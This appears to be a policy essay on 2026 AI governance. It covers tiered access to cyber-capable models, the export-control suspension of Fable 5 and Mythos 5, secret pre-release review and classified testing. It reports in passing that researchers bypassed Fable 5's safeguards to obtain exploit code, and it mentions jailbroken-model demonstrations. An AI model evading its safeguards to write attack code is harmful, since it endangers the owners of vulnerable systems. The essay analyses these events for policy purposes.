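In 2026 developers increasingly used their control of access to release their riskiest models in stages. On 7 April, Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it would not make its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. It said the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it.

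These were Anthropic's claims about its own product, but the maintainers of OpenBSD and two other projects had already fixed the flaws it described. Independent tests of a newer version followed in May. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that this version completed both of the UK institute's "cyber ranges", simulated networks for practising attacks. It succeeded in six of ten attempts on one and three of ten on the other, which no model had completed before. Success on a practice network does not prove that a model could break into a well-defended company, but the results support Anthropic's decision to be careful.

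Anthropic chose who got the model. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits. The selection was practical because fixing one flaw in a popular browser protects everyone who uses it. It also favoured very large American companies, some of which had invested in Anthropic.

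Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, reports that the company added about 150 organisations based in more than 15 countries to the project, after several weeks of work with the first partners, the security industry and the US government. They included suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic looked for organisations where a successful attack could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each organisation also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also received access.

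By then the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic said the harder job was now to verify them, report them and get them fixed, so access to the model was only part of what defenders needed.

### One model with two sets of limits

In the 2 June announcement, Anthropic also said that it had not yet built the safeguards a general release would need, and that as far as it knew, no other developer had either. On 9 June it released Fable 5 to the public and said its safeguards were now robust enough. The company had been improving them for months, and final test results may have arrived between the two statements. But outsiders had no part in deciding that the safeguards were good enough, and had at most a week's notice.

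Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on the same day. They are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 is for Glasswing partners and has the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. The hospital's tester and a member of the public can therefore send the same request to the same weights and get different results because of their accounts.

In August Anthropic added a way to use Mythos without direct access to it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that direct access carries the greatest risk, because a malicious user can try to steer the model. Business customers of Anthropic's Claude Security product can instead have Mythos scan their own code, and they receive only a list of flaws and suggested repairs. The hospital could use this to find and fix the flaw in its billing system, but its tester would still need direct access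 to prove that someone could use the flaw to break in.

On 6 October Anthropic opened applications for three levels of access to its strongest models and moved the Glasswing members to the highest. An established testing firm can qualify for the middle level with one recognised credential, such as an industry accreditation. A smaller firm without one needs at least two certified testers, public information about its services, evidence of recent work and a business registration at least a year old. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applications for the highest level.

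### OpenAI's tiers

OpenAI began with wider access and looser vetting. It launched its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February with automated identity checks and later added tiers for people willing to prove that they were cybersecurity defenders, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. In April, while Anthropic was withholding Mythos Preview from the public, OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber with tiered access, Anews reported.

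The programme is now called Daybreak. Its two special tiers, Blue and Red, resemble the lower two of Anthropic's three:

| Tier | Who can apply | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Defensive work such as analysing malware and confirming flaws |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests and the tools for them |
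| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals for defensive work on several models, but not on Astra |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | Authorised break-in tests, with fewer refusals on Astra and access to specialised security models |

At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra's most advanced cyber abilities. By late November, any organisation with Red approval could use Astra with fewer refusals if its account included the model. Blue members and ordinary customers got Astra with its standard safeguards. GPT-6 Cyber, a newer model built for security work, requires Red and another approval.

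OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes how the company vets an organisation, which cannot get access through a contract alone. An outside firm, Persona, verifies the business, and then OpenAI checks its eligibility and suitability. OpenAI says it weighs identity and trust, risk, the intended use and the applicant's ability to "strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". These criteria are harder to check than Anthropic's list of credentials, and the last one lets OpenAI judge how useful an applicant is as well as how safe.

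### Public decisions by private staff

Anthropic and OpenAI now decide which defenders get the best tools. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes organisations lobbying Anthropic for two months to get Mythos Preview. It adds that selective access lets both companies sell dangerous abilities while keeping them from criminals. A security firm that gets early access can find flaws that its competitors miss and win their customers. Neither programme's published rules describe an appeal to anyone outside the company. An applicant whom Anthropic rejects may reapply after seven days.

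The same controls can protect the developer's business. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Fable 5 gives weaker answers to questions about building cutting-edge AI. Its classifiers also guard against distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. Anthropic has a safety reason for both limits, since a copied model could reach the public without safeguards, and a commercial reason, since the people most affected include its competitors. An outsider cannot tell from a weakened answer which reason mattered more.

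The companies' best reply is that someone has to act while the request is being processed, and only the developer can do that on its own service. A regulator who reads about the stolen hospital records the next morning cannot stop the theft. Anthropic also could not have avoided a public decision in April, because no US statute specified who should receive a model like Mythos Preview, and releasing it to everyone or to no one would also have been a choice by private staff. Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models within six to twelve months, so waiting for Congress might have used up the time defenders needed.

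This reply justifies letting developers run the filters and cut off accounts. It is a weaker argument for letting them choose who gets access, because that decision takes days or weeks and could be made outside the company. Banks, for instance, screen payments in seconds against sanctions lists that governments write. A public body could likewise set the conditions for access to a model and hear appeals, while the developer checked each request. Such a body would need technical staff and protection from political favouritism, or those seeking access would just lobby it instead of the developer.

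When Anthropic launched Glasswing, it said that an independent body of companies and public institutions might eventually be best placed to run large cybersecurity projects of this kind. In early December, Anthropic was still deciding most applications itself.

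## Can the executive branch delay or halt the release of a model?

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, the Commerce Department sent the company a letter that led it to switch the model off for every customer. No act of Congress requires government approval before a developer releases an AI model, and President Trump had signed an executive order ten days earlier that disclaimed any such requirement. Commerce relied on export control law instead. The episode suggests that the executive branch can halt a model for a few weeks if the developer obeys, but its power to keep a model off the market against the developer's will is much less certain.

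### The June order

Trump planned to sign the order on 21 May but called off the signing that day because he disliked "certain aspects" of the text, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). He reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, his former AI czar, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026). He signed a narrower version on 2 June.

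The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) is mainly about hacking. It directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, to develop a classified test of models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the threshold above which a model is a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon, but was poor at hacking, would therefore not be covered.

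A developer can ask whether an unfinished model is covered and, if it is, let the government test it. The developer and the government then work together to choose "trusted partners" that get the model early, such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

Trump's executive order allows a voluntary federal review of up to 30 days, counted back from the date when the developer plans to give the model to other trusted partners. News organisations, including PBS in *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026), described it as a review of up to a month before public release. If a developer plans to supply banks and power companies on 1 September and the public on 1 October, the government could have the model from 2 August, two months before the public. The order doesn't limit how long the partner stage lasts, and it gives officials no power to extend the 30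 days or forbid a release if the tests go badly.

Some of this testing already existed. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, had voluntary agreements with developers. Officials finished the new framework by the order's deadline of 1 August and presented it to leading developers three days later, but did not publish it.

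Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on the day of that meeting, relied on unnamed sources for its account of the framework. They said the framework excludes open models and covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either criterion. During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees could use it and detailed logs of who did. Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form, which makes the tests more realistic but leaves less time to fix any problems found.

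The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026). Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports a worry in the industry that other companies may stay out simply because they know too little about the arrangement.

### The letter to Anthropic

Commerce's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, while the framework was still unwritten. It was an "is informed" letter, which lets the department's Bureau of Industry and Security tell one company, in confidence, that it needs a licence for a particular export. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains that Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The requirement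 also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff.

Under the letter, a Canadian programmer working on a temporary visa for a software company in Seattle would have lost access to Fable, while her American colleagues could go on using it. Anthropic could see her employer's account and the prompts sent from it, but not who was typing or what passport they held. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Anthropic therefore suspended both models for everyone and left its other models available.

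On 18 June, members of the House of Representatives questioned the department's action in *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Five days later, Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick partly relaxed the licence requirement on 26 June. His second letter exempted certain trusted partners and their foreign employees, along with Anthropic's foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5. Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore returned first, to a set of American organisations that defend critical infrastructure. Commerce dropped the requirement for both models on 30 June, after 18 days according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic restored public access to Fable on 1 July.

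### Was the danger serious enough?

The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic later said that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. According to press reports that Mayer Brown summarises, an American company took the matter to senior officials. If the method worked more widely, anyone with a Fable account, including a foreign intelligence service, might be able to use Mythos's hacking capabilities.

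Officials had good reasons to take Amazon's finding seriously. Anthropic itself describes Mythos 5, which shares Fable's weights, as better at finding and exploiting flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. On the evening of 12 June, nobody could be sure whether Amazon had found an isolated gap or the start of a general method. Mayer Brown doubts the legal theory behind the letter but accepts that the public record supports the fear that foreign military intelligence could use the model. The pressure also led Anthropic to train a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, and Lutnick acknowledged in his second letter that the company had addressed risks, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

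Anthropic's strongest evidence against the suspension was that all eight other models it tested could write the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its own small models, and Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese developer. More than 100 security specialists reportedly also argued that Fable and Mythos were not uniquely capable. If so, the suspension did little to hinder attackers, who could switch to another model.

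Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, and the result does not fully address the government's worry about what the next bypass might unlock. But a comparison with other models is quick to run, and officials could have asked for one before acting. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that no interagency review took place and that the law did not require one. Anthropic had worked with the government to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch, but this did not stop officials from acting once a new report appeared.

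The suspension also hurt defenders. Axios describes allies whose cyber capabilities suffered from the loss, and parts of the NSA reportedly lost access. The new classifier, added as a fix, flags more harmless requests during routine coding. *Fable's Return and Fallout* records users' complaints about this after the model returned.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, issued on the evening of the letter, Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments. It wanted Congress to create a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It also warned that recalling a model over one narrow bypass would stop nearly all new releases if applied as a general standard, because every developer's safeguards have such weaknesses.

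### Is access to a model an export?

Commerce cited two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The letter applied well beyond those countries and covered the Canadian programmer in Seattle. Commerce did not explain in the letter what military intelligence use it meant to prevent.

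Both provisions also require an export, which usually means sending an item abroad. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States also counts, as a "deemed export." A Fable user receives only answers, not the weights or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat such an exchange as a release of the model's technology.

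Commerce's past advice supports that view. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau told companies that using software remotely was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Mayer Brown adds that a bill pending in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the bureau power over remote access. The bill is weaker evidence than the opinions, since Congress sometimes passes a law to confirm a power an agency may already have.

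The government's best reply is that foreign laboratories can use distillation to copy a model's abilities, as Anthropic has often complained, so access might amount to a slow transfer of the technology. The Harvard essay compares this to ordinary software. With a lot of work, engineers can sometimes reverse-engineer a finished program into something like its source code, yet the rules on deemed exports exclude the finished program. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation probably does not make access to a model a controlled release.

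The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested another route, in which an individual answer might count as controlled technology if it contained information needed to build something the regulations already restrict. This argument would support an order against particular kinds of output, such as working attack code, better than a letter that restricted two entire models. Commerce would have a stronger case if a developer tried to send the weights abroad, because the recipient would have the model itself.

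The challengers therefore seem to have the better legal argument, but Anthropic switched the models off the same evening. Wilful violations of the export law can carry up to 20 years in prison, so few executives would keep serving customers while they waited for a judge. Commerce withdrew the requirement a week after Legion LegalTech sued, which may leave a court with little to decide. The executive branch can use a letter with a doubtful legal basis to keep a model offline for as long as the lawsuit takes.

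### What "voluntary" means after Fable

*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners when the company was preparing to launch it, two weeks after the letter. Mayer Brown quotes a developer's announcement of 26 June, evidently OpenAI's, which says that the company had shown the government what the models could do and would release them first to a "small group of trusted partners". It had also told the government who those partners were. The company called this a short-term step while it worked with officials on a repeatable process for later releases.

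This is the clearest public example of the arrangement delaying a release, and it happened before the framework existed. OpenAI could legally have refused a request, but it had just seen Anthropic lose two models overnight, which gave it strong reason to agree. The order does not require anyone to disclose which models the government reviews or what it finds, so outsiders learn about later reviews only if a company or an official chooses to mention them.

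When the government lifted the controls and Anthropic's models returned, the company made four promises. It will give government testers earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, warn officials quickly about serious bypasses, supply staff and computing power for joint research, and help write a common industry standard. A regulator might demand similar commitments. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, describes the resulting arrangement as a "fragile truce".

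The order is also less voluntary for a company that wants federal contracts. It disclaims any mandatory licence for developing or releasing a model, but it does not restrict what agencies may demand as buyers. If a developer declined the review and then bid to supply a model to the Treasury, which helps run the framework, the Treasury could ask for the test results as a condition of the contract. The order gives the developer no right to object in court. A developer that hopes to sell to the Pentagon faces a greater risk, since the D.C. Circuit has let the department exclude a supplier partly because its model refused requests. Officials who distrust an untested model could try a similar argument.

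In SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models*, Collin Hogue-Spears of Black Duck, a software security company, calls voluntary review "the legal ceiling on executive AI review without Congress". The Biden administration went somewhat further in 2023, when it used the Defense Production Act to require developers to report the results of their safety tests, under an order that Trump revoked in January 2025. But reporting results is a smaller demand than handing over a model, so Hogue-Spears may still be right that the president cannot make developers submit models for testing without Congress.

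### How far each power reaches

An administration could also try to stop a release under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president restrict dealings in which foreigners have an interest once he has declared a national emergency over a foreign threat. The Treasury has used the act to restrict some cloud services to Russia. But the act does not allow controls on "informational materials", and a model's answers may well qualify. The existing emergency order on communications technology was also written to deal with imports from foreign adversaries. According to the Harvard essay, this route is even weaker than export controls. A president could write a new declaration to fit AI models, but it could not remove the exception for informational materials.

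| Power | What it can do to a release | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing | Delay it by agreement and find problems before launch | The developer can refuse, or release the model despite a bad result |
| Export controls | Stop foreign access within hours | Doubtful legal basis for remote access, and no direct control over use by Americans |
| Procurement pressure | Make refusal expensive for a company that sells to the government | Cannot stop sales to the public |
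| Emergency economic powers | Restrict services to foreigners after a declared emergency | Exception for informational materials, and little reach over purely domestic use |

The letter caused a complete shutdown only because Anthropic could not tell foreigners from Americans. Anthropic already asks individuals in its security programme for photo identification. If developers extended such checks to all their customers and recorded nationality, a future letter might leave a model available to Americans. Such a letter would be much less useful to an official who feared that the model was dangerous in anyone's hands.

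Procurement pressure can cost a developer a great deal without affecting what the public can use. Anthropic, for example, launched Fable 5 while the Pentagon was excluding the company from defence contracts.

Voluntary testing is the only one of these powers designed to find out whether a model is dangerous, so officials who act after it are likely to make better decisions. It works partly because the others exist, since a developer that refuses might receive a letter. But a threat that depends on a weak reading of the law may become less credible if a court rejects that reading. All four powers also become much less effective once a developer has published a model's weights.

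### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy on AI, which his administration now calls "super intelligence". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* lists three other members: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Department of Defense and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office.

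Trump created the force by announcement, so it has only the legal powers its members already hold, which are considerable. Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA, whose director decides which models the June order covers. Michael wrote the Pentagon's case against Anthropic in March, and Kupor's office blocked Claude on the day Trump told agencies to stop using it. None of the four comes from the Commerce Department, which sent the June letter and could send another.

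The force has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and the role government should play. STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026), relaying Reuters, adds that the force will look at how companies report breaches and hacks involving AI, and how the government could respond better with its existing powers. Axios' September *Scoop* (2026) found that the new framework contained no process for companies to report such incidents publicly.

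Clayton's comments suggest that he does not plan to slow developers down. "The risk of not being first is high," he told the *Wall Street Journal*. The law firm Crowell & Moring also sees a lighter approach in the voluntary accord that six technology companies signed with Trump just before he created the force (*White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026).

On 3 December members of the administration's "AI task force", apparently the same body, met those companies to discuss carrying out the accord. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January.

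## What is decided in classified briefings and tests, and who can check it?

The June executive order directed officials to measure models' hacking abilities with a classified test, so outsiders will not learn what the test involves and may not learn which models did worryingly well. Intelligence agencies were already trying out models in secret, and companies were briefing Congress behind closed doors. This secrecy excludes the public, as well as many officials and engineers who could correct a mistake before someone acts on it.

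### How a secret finding travels

American officials may classify information if its release could damage national security. To read it, a person needs a security clearance of the right level and a "need to know", meaning that their job requires that particular information. In the podcast *The Double Black Box* (Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja, 2025), Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and former government lawyer, gives the example of a Justice Department lawyer on a case about nuclear secrets, who can see those secrets but not the files on a counter-terrorism operation.

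Any summary loses detail, but classification also excludes people who would normally notice what is missing. Suppose a tester at the NSA finds that a new model can break into an air base's payroll system. She writes in a forty-page report that she gave the model a password to start with and that the attack took three days. Her supervisor cuts the report to one page. The agency's director then mentions the result in two sentences to a Commerce Department official who is deciding whether to restrict the model. If that official lacks clearance for the full report, he never learns about the password. He also can't ask the developer whether it has fixed the problem unless its engineers have clearances too.

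Members of Congress can see classified material without a clearance because of their office, but their staff need clearances. The Constitution protects what members say in official proceedings. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee hearing. The Supreme Court held that prosecutors could not question him about it. That protection does not cover press conferences, and either chamber can punish a member who leaks. Most members therefore describe classified briefings only in general terms.

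Company employees with clearances promise not to disclose what they learn, even to colleagues. If an Anthropic engineer saw how Mythos got past a defence in a classified test, they might be unable to tell the team that trains the company's classifiers. But the government can generally classify only information that it owns, produces or controls, so Anthropic was free to announce the flaws Mythos found in public software, while the agencies controlled information about what it found on their networks.

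In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic briefed House Homeland Security Committee staff on their new models in separate classified sessions, Anews reports. A committee aide called the sessions "proactive engagement" and said they touched on a White House memo accusing China of copying American models, but this told outsiders nothing about what the models could do. The separate sessions probably protected each company's trade secrets, but they also meant that neither company could challenge the other's claims. In the same week, committee members watched a demonstration of jailbroken models, which people had altered to bypass their safeguards. Representative August Pfluger discussed that demonstration openly, calling it "very scary".

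### Private meetings

Other important meetings in 2026 were private, but press reports do not describe them as classified. In late April the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director met technology and cybersecurity companies, and separately their trade groups, to discuss the dangers of models such as Mythos. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported the meetings on 4 May, along with a plan under consideration for the Pentagon to test models that federal, state and local governments use.

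A person who repeats classified information can lose their clearance or go to prison, while someone who describes a private, unclassified meeting risks, at most, being sued over a confidentiality agreement and not being invited back. Journalists can also request unclassified documents under the Freedom of Information Act. The government may withhold trade secrets and internal advice, but courts are less likely to let it withhold a finished policy that it is already applying.

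The August framework for reviewing models before release seems to be private in this sense, although its hacking test is classified. *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* reports that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI reviewed a draft. On 4 August officials presented the framework to a group that reportedly also included Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia (The Standard, *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release*). Semafor reported that officials told the companies they would not publish the framework but planned a public event to promote it. More than a month later the White House had still not released the text, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

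A coalition of groups from the left and right asked for the framework to be published. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that only the big companies have read the rules. A start-up with a powerful new model would have to ask officials whether the framework covered it, while OpenAI already has a good idea of how those officials think. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was building a "de facto licensing regime".

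A columnist defends the White House in Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*. He argues that officials have no real safety standard to hide, because the science is too young, and compares AI with the aeroplanes of the 1920s. But that history also supports publication. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 required the Commerce Department to investigate crashes and publish their causes, which helped later designers avoid the same mistakes.

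### Who tests the models

In early May CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, announced agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release. It had also renegotiated its earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

The announcement disappeared from the center's website within days. Gold reports in *‘It feels like early COVID’* that the White House asked the center to remove it because it would conflict with the coming executive order. The White House also told the center to stop communicating with the public and not to meet with other agencies. Some officials wanted to route testing through the NSA instead. Others objected that only CAISI had the right staff and that the NSA's rules on sensitive information would complicate the work.

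By November the center had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Two former officials said its staff had been told to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of its senior officials would move there.

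Critics told AP that the White House might soften the center's findings to please the industry, while others thought being closer to the president could bring the center more money and attention. Both could happen. A tester with more influence in the White House also has more to lose by reporting a result the president dislikes. When the center still published its work, outsiders could compare its findings with what officials later did.

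### What did Mythos break into?

At a public Senate hearing on 11 June, Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that Mythos had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks. He attributed this claim to General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA. Warner was arguing for faster testing of models before release, according to IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*.

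Twelve days later, an unnamed US official gave the Associated Press a more cautious account, which appears in SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says*. The official said that Anthropic and intelligence agencies had tested Mythos on highly sensitive government systems as part of Project Glasswing. The official also said that Mythos had found certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

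A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker still has to exploit, and other defenses may stop the attacker after that. If the system is on a classified network with no connection to the internet, the attacker would also have to gain access to that network first.

Suppose the agencies tested 20 systems and Mythos found flaws in 18 of them on the first morning. If it turned only two of those flaws into working attacks, Warner's claim was badly wrong. If it had broken into all 18 systems by the third day, he was wrong only about the speed. The official's statement is true in both cases, so it corrects Warner without showing how wrong he was.

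Outsiders could reasonably conclude that the tests took place and that Mythos quickly found real flaws. They could not tell which version of Mythos the agencies used, how many systems "almost all" referred to, or whether the testers gave it passwords or source code. They also could not tell whether human testers would have done as well. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, reported that a two-person team had got into an American weapon system within an hour and taken full control within a day. Without a comparison with human testers, even an accurate account of the Mythos tests would not show how much danger the model added.

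Warner spoke the day before the Commerce Department's letter led Anthropic to take Fable and Mythos offline, and the official's account appeared while both were still suspended. The letter gave no details of the security concern, so the public could not tell whether these tests had influenced the letter.

### The double black box

Anyone with the full test report could probably answer most of these questions about Mythos. But Deeks argues in a 2025 book, which she summarises in Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, that AI also creates a problem that access to secret files cannot solve. The outer box is the secrecy around national security decisions. The inner box is the AI system, which often reaches conclusions in ways even its programmers cannot follow. Together they make it harder to tell whether officials are acting lawfully and competently, to hold anyone responsible for mistakes,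 and to make officials justify their choices.

In the Miller Center's book excerpt *Losing public law values*, Deeks explains that a government lawyer checking whether an AI system is legal may be unable to trace the data a contractor used to train it, or to learn what it weighs in its predictions. Engineers then make some of the legal choices. In a podcast, she describes an experiment in which 52 programmers, in three groups, wrote software to detect speeding from the same driving data. One group followed the letter of the law, another its intent, and the third a detailed specification. Their programs issued very different numbers of tickets, partly because the programmers had to decide whether three seconds over the limit counted. The laws of war leave much more open to interpretation than a speed limit does.

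Responsibility also becomes harder to assign. After a drone strike kills civilians, secrecy may prevent outsiders from learning whether the Pentagon or the CIA carried it out. If an AI system chose the target, investigators may also disagree about whether to blame the officer, the agency's engineers or the contractor. Deeks calls this "double unaccountability".

Alan Rozenshtein, who hosted the podcast, objected that people are black boxes too, since they invent reasons for their decisions without realising it, and that engineers can test and retrain a machine more directly than a person. Deeks replied that Congress can keep questioning a Treasury secretary until the answers make sense, which might be harder with a machine. She accepts that research into how models work could make them less opaque, but expects many of her concerns to remain.

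The inner box, the difficulty of seeing how a model reaches its outputs, matters much more for some decisions than for others. People can count the flaws Mythos found without understanding how it found them, so better access to the test results would settle most of that dispute. But if a model recommends bombing a building because it has identified soldiers inside, an officer needs to know the basis for that identification, and a higher clearance will not help her find out.

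### Who can look inside?

Several institutions can check secret decisions, although each has only part of the access or power it would need.

| Check | What it can examine | What it can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence committees | Classified programmes | Demand answers, restrict funds, start a process to release secrets | Little technical expertise |
| Inspectors general | Their own agency's records and staff | Investigate, then report to the agency's head and Congress | The president can dismiss them |
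| GAO | Most agencies' records, with less access to intelligence work | Audit and publish unclassified findings | Cannot order changes |
| Courts | Evidence in the cases before them | Order the government to stop | Depend on someone bringing a case |
| UK AI Security Institute | Models that developers let it test | Publish results that outsiders can compare | No authority over US agencies |

The intelligence committees could act fastest in a case like Warner's, because they can ask the NSA for the test report and question the people who wrote it. But Deeks notes that Congress struggles to understand technically complex programmes even when it has access to them. She proposes a law, modelled on the rules for covert action, that would require the president to personally approve high-risk uses of AI and notify Congress. Patel (2025), in *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security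 and AI*, doubts that this would fit every system. A covert operation is a single event that the president can report, but a model helping to run a battle may be in use all day, so Congress would have to define which of the model's decisions the law covers.

Inspectors general work inside the agencies and can usually read classified files, but their independence is less secure. President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025, including the Pentagon's. A defence secretary can also stop an investigation by the Pentagon's inspector general on national security grounds, but must explain the decision to Congress. The GAO is better protected because it works for Congress, though intelligence agencies can withhold more from it than other agencies can.

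Courts sometimes read evidence that one side never sees. The special court that oversees foreign intelligence surveillance usually hears only from the government, so officials who misunderstand their own tools can mislead it. Deeks describes a case in which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence misunderstood how NSA surveillance worked and so gave the court a false account of it. Congress has required officials to review the court's significant opinions for release. Patel credits the published versions with showing the public how some programmes worked and whether agencies obeyed the rules. In ordinary lawsuits, the government can ask a judge to exclude evidence as a state secret, which sometimes ends the case.

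Deeks also hopes that allies and technology companies will restrain agencies that depend on their help. Patel doubted in 2025 that companies would do so, because they were eagerly promoting military AI. Anthropic's refusal the following year showed that one company was willing to try, but the Pentagon's response made it riskier for others to do the same.

The UK AI Security Institute avoids much of the secrecy problem by testing models on simulated networks. Its published results on Mythos let outsiders see how often the model failed without exposing a flaw in any real system. Although the institute has about eight times CAISI's budget, it still relies on developers for access, and it chooses what to publish itself. Its results also cannot show how a model would perform against a particular American network.

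### What could officials publish safely?

The government has good reasons to keep some findings secret. Attackers can exploit a flaw that is announced before it is fixed. Details of a test may reveal how an agency gathers intelligence or defends its networks. Developers will share more about unreleased models if they trust officials to protect their trade secrets. Publishing the exact test questions would let developers train a model to pass. Some tests also require secret material. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Gold that only the government can adequately measure whether a model knows classified information and might leak it.

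Semafor's columnist adds that early access to models could help the government's own hacking operations. For the public, this is a weaker reason for secrecy, because an agency that wants to use a flaw against an enemy has a reason not to tell the software's maker, which leaves everyone else who runs the software exposed.

Officials could respect all of these reasons for secrecy and still disclose some information. They could name the models they have reviewed, explain in general terms which models the framework covers, and state whether a review led to changes. They could also publish their legal interpretations with sensitive passages removed, as the surveillance court does. For tests on real systems, they could publish totals after the owners had repaired the flaws. The GAO's 2018 report is a useful precedent because it did not identify the weapon system but still distinguished getting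 into it from taking control of it.

A similar statement about Mythos could have said how many systems were tested, how many the model broke into, how long that took, what help it received, and whether the flaws had been fixed. If even the totals were too sensitive in June, officials could have shown them to cleared GAO auditors and published them later.

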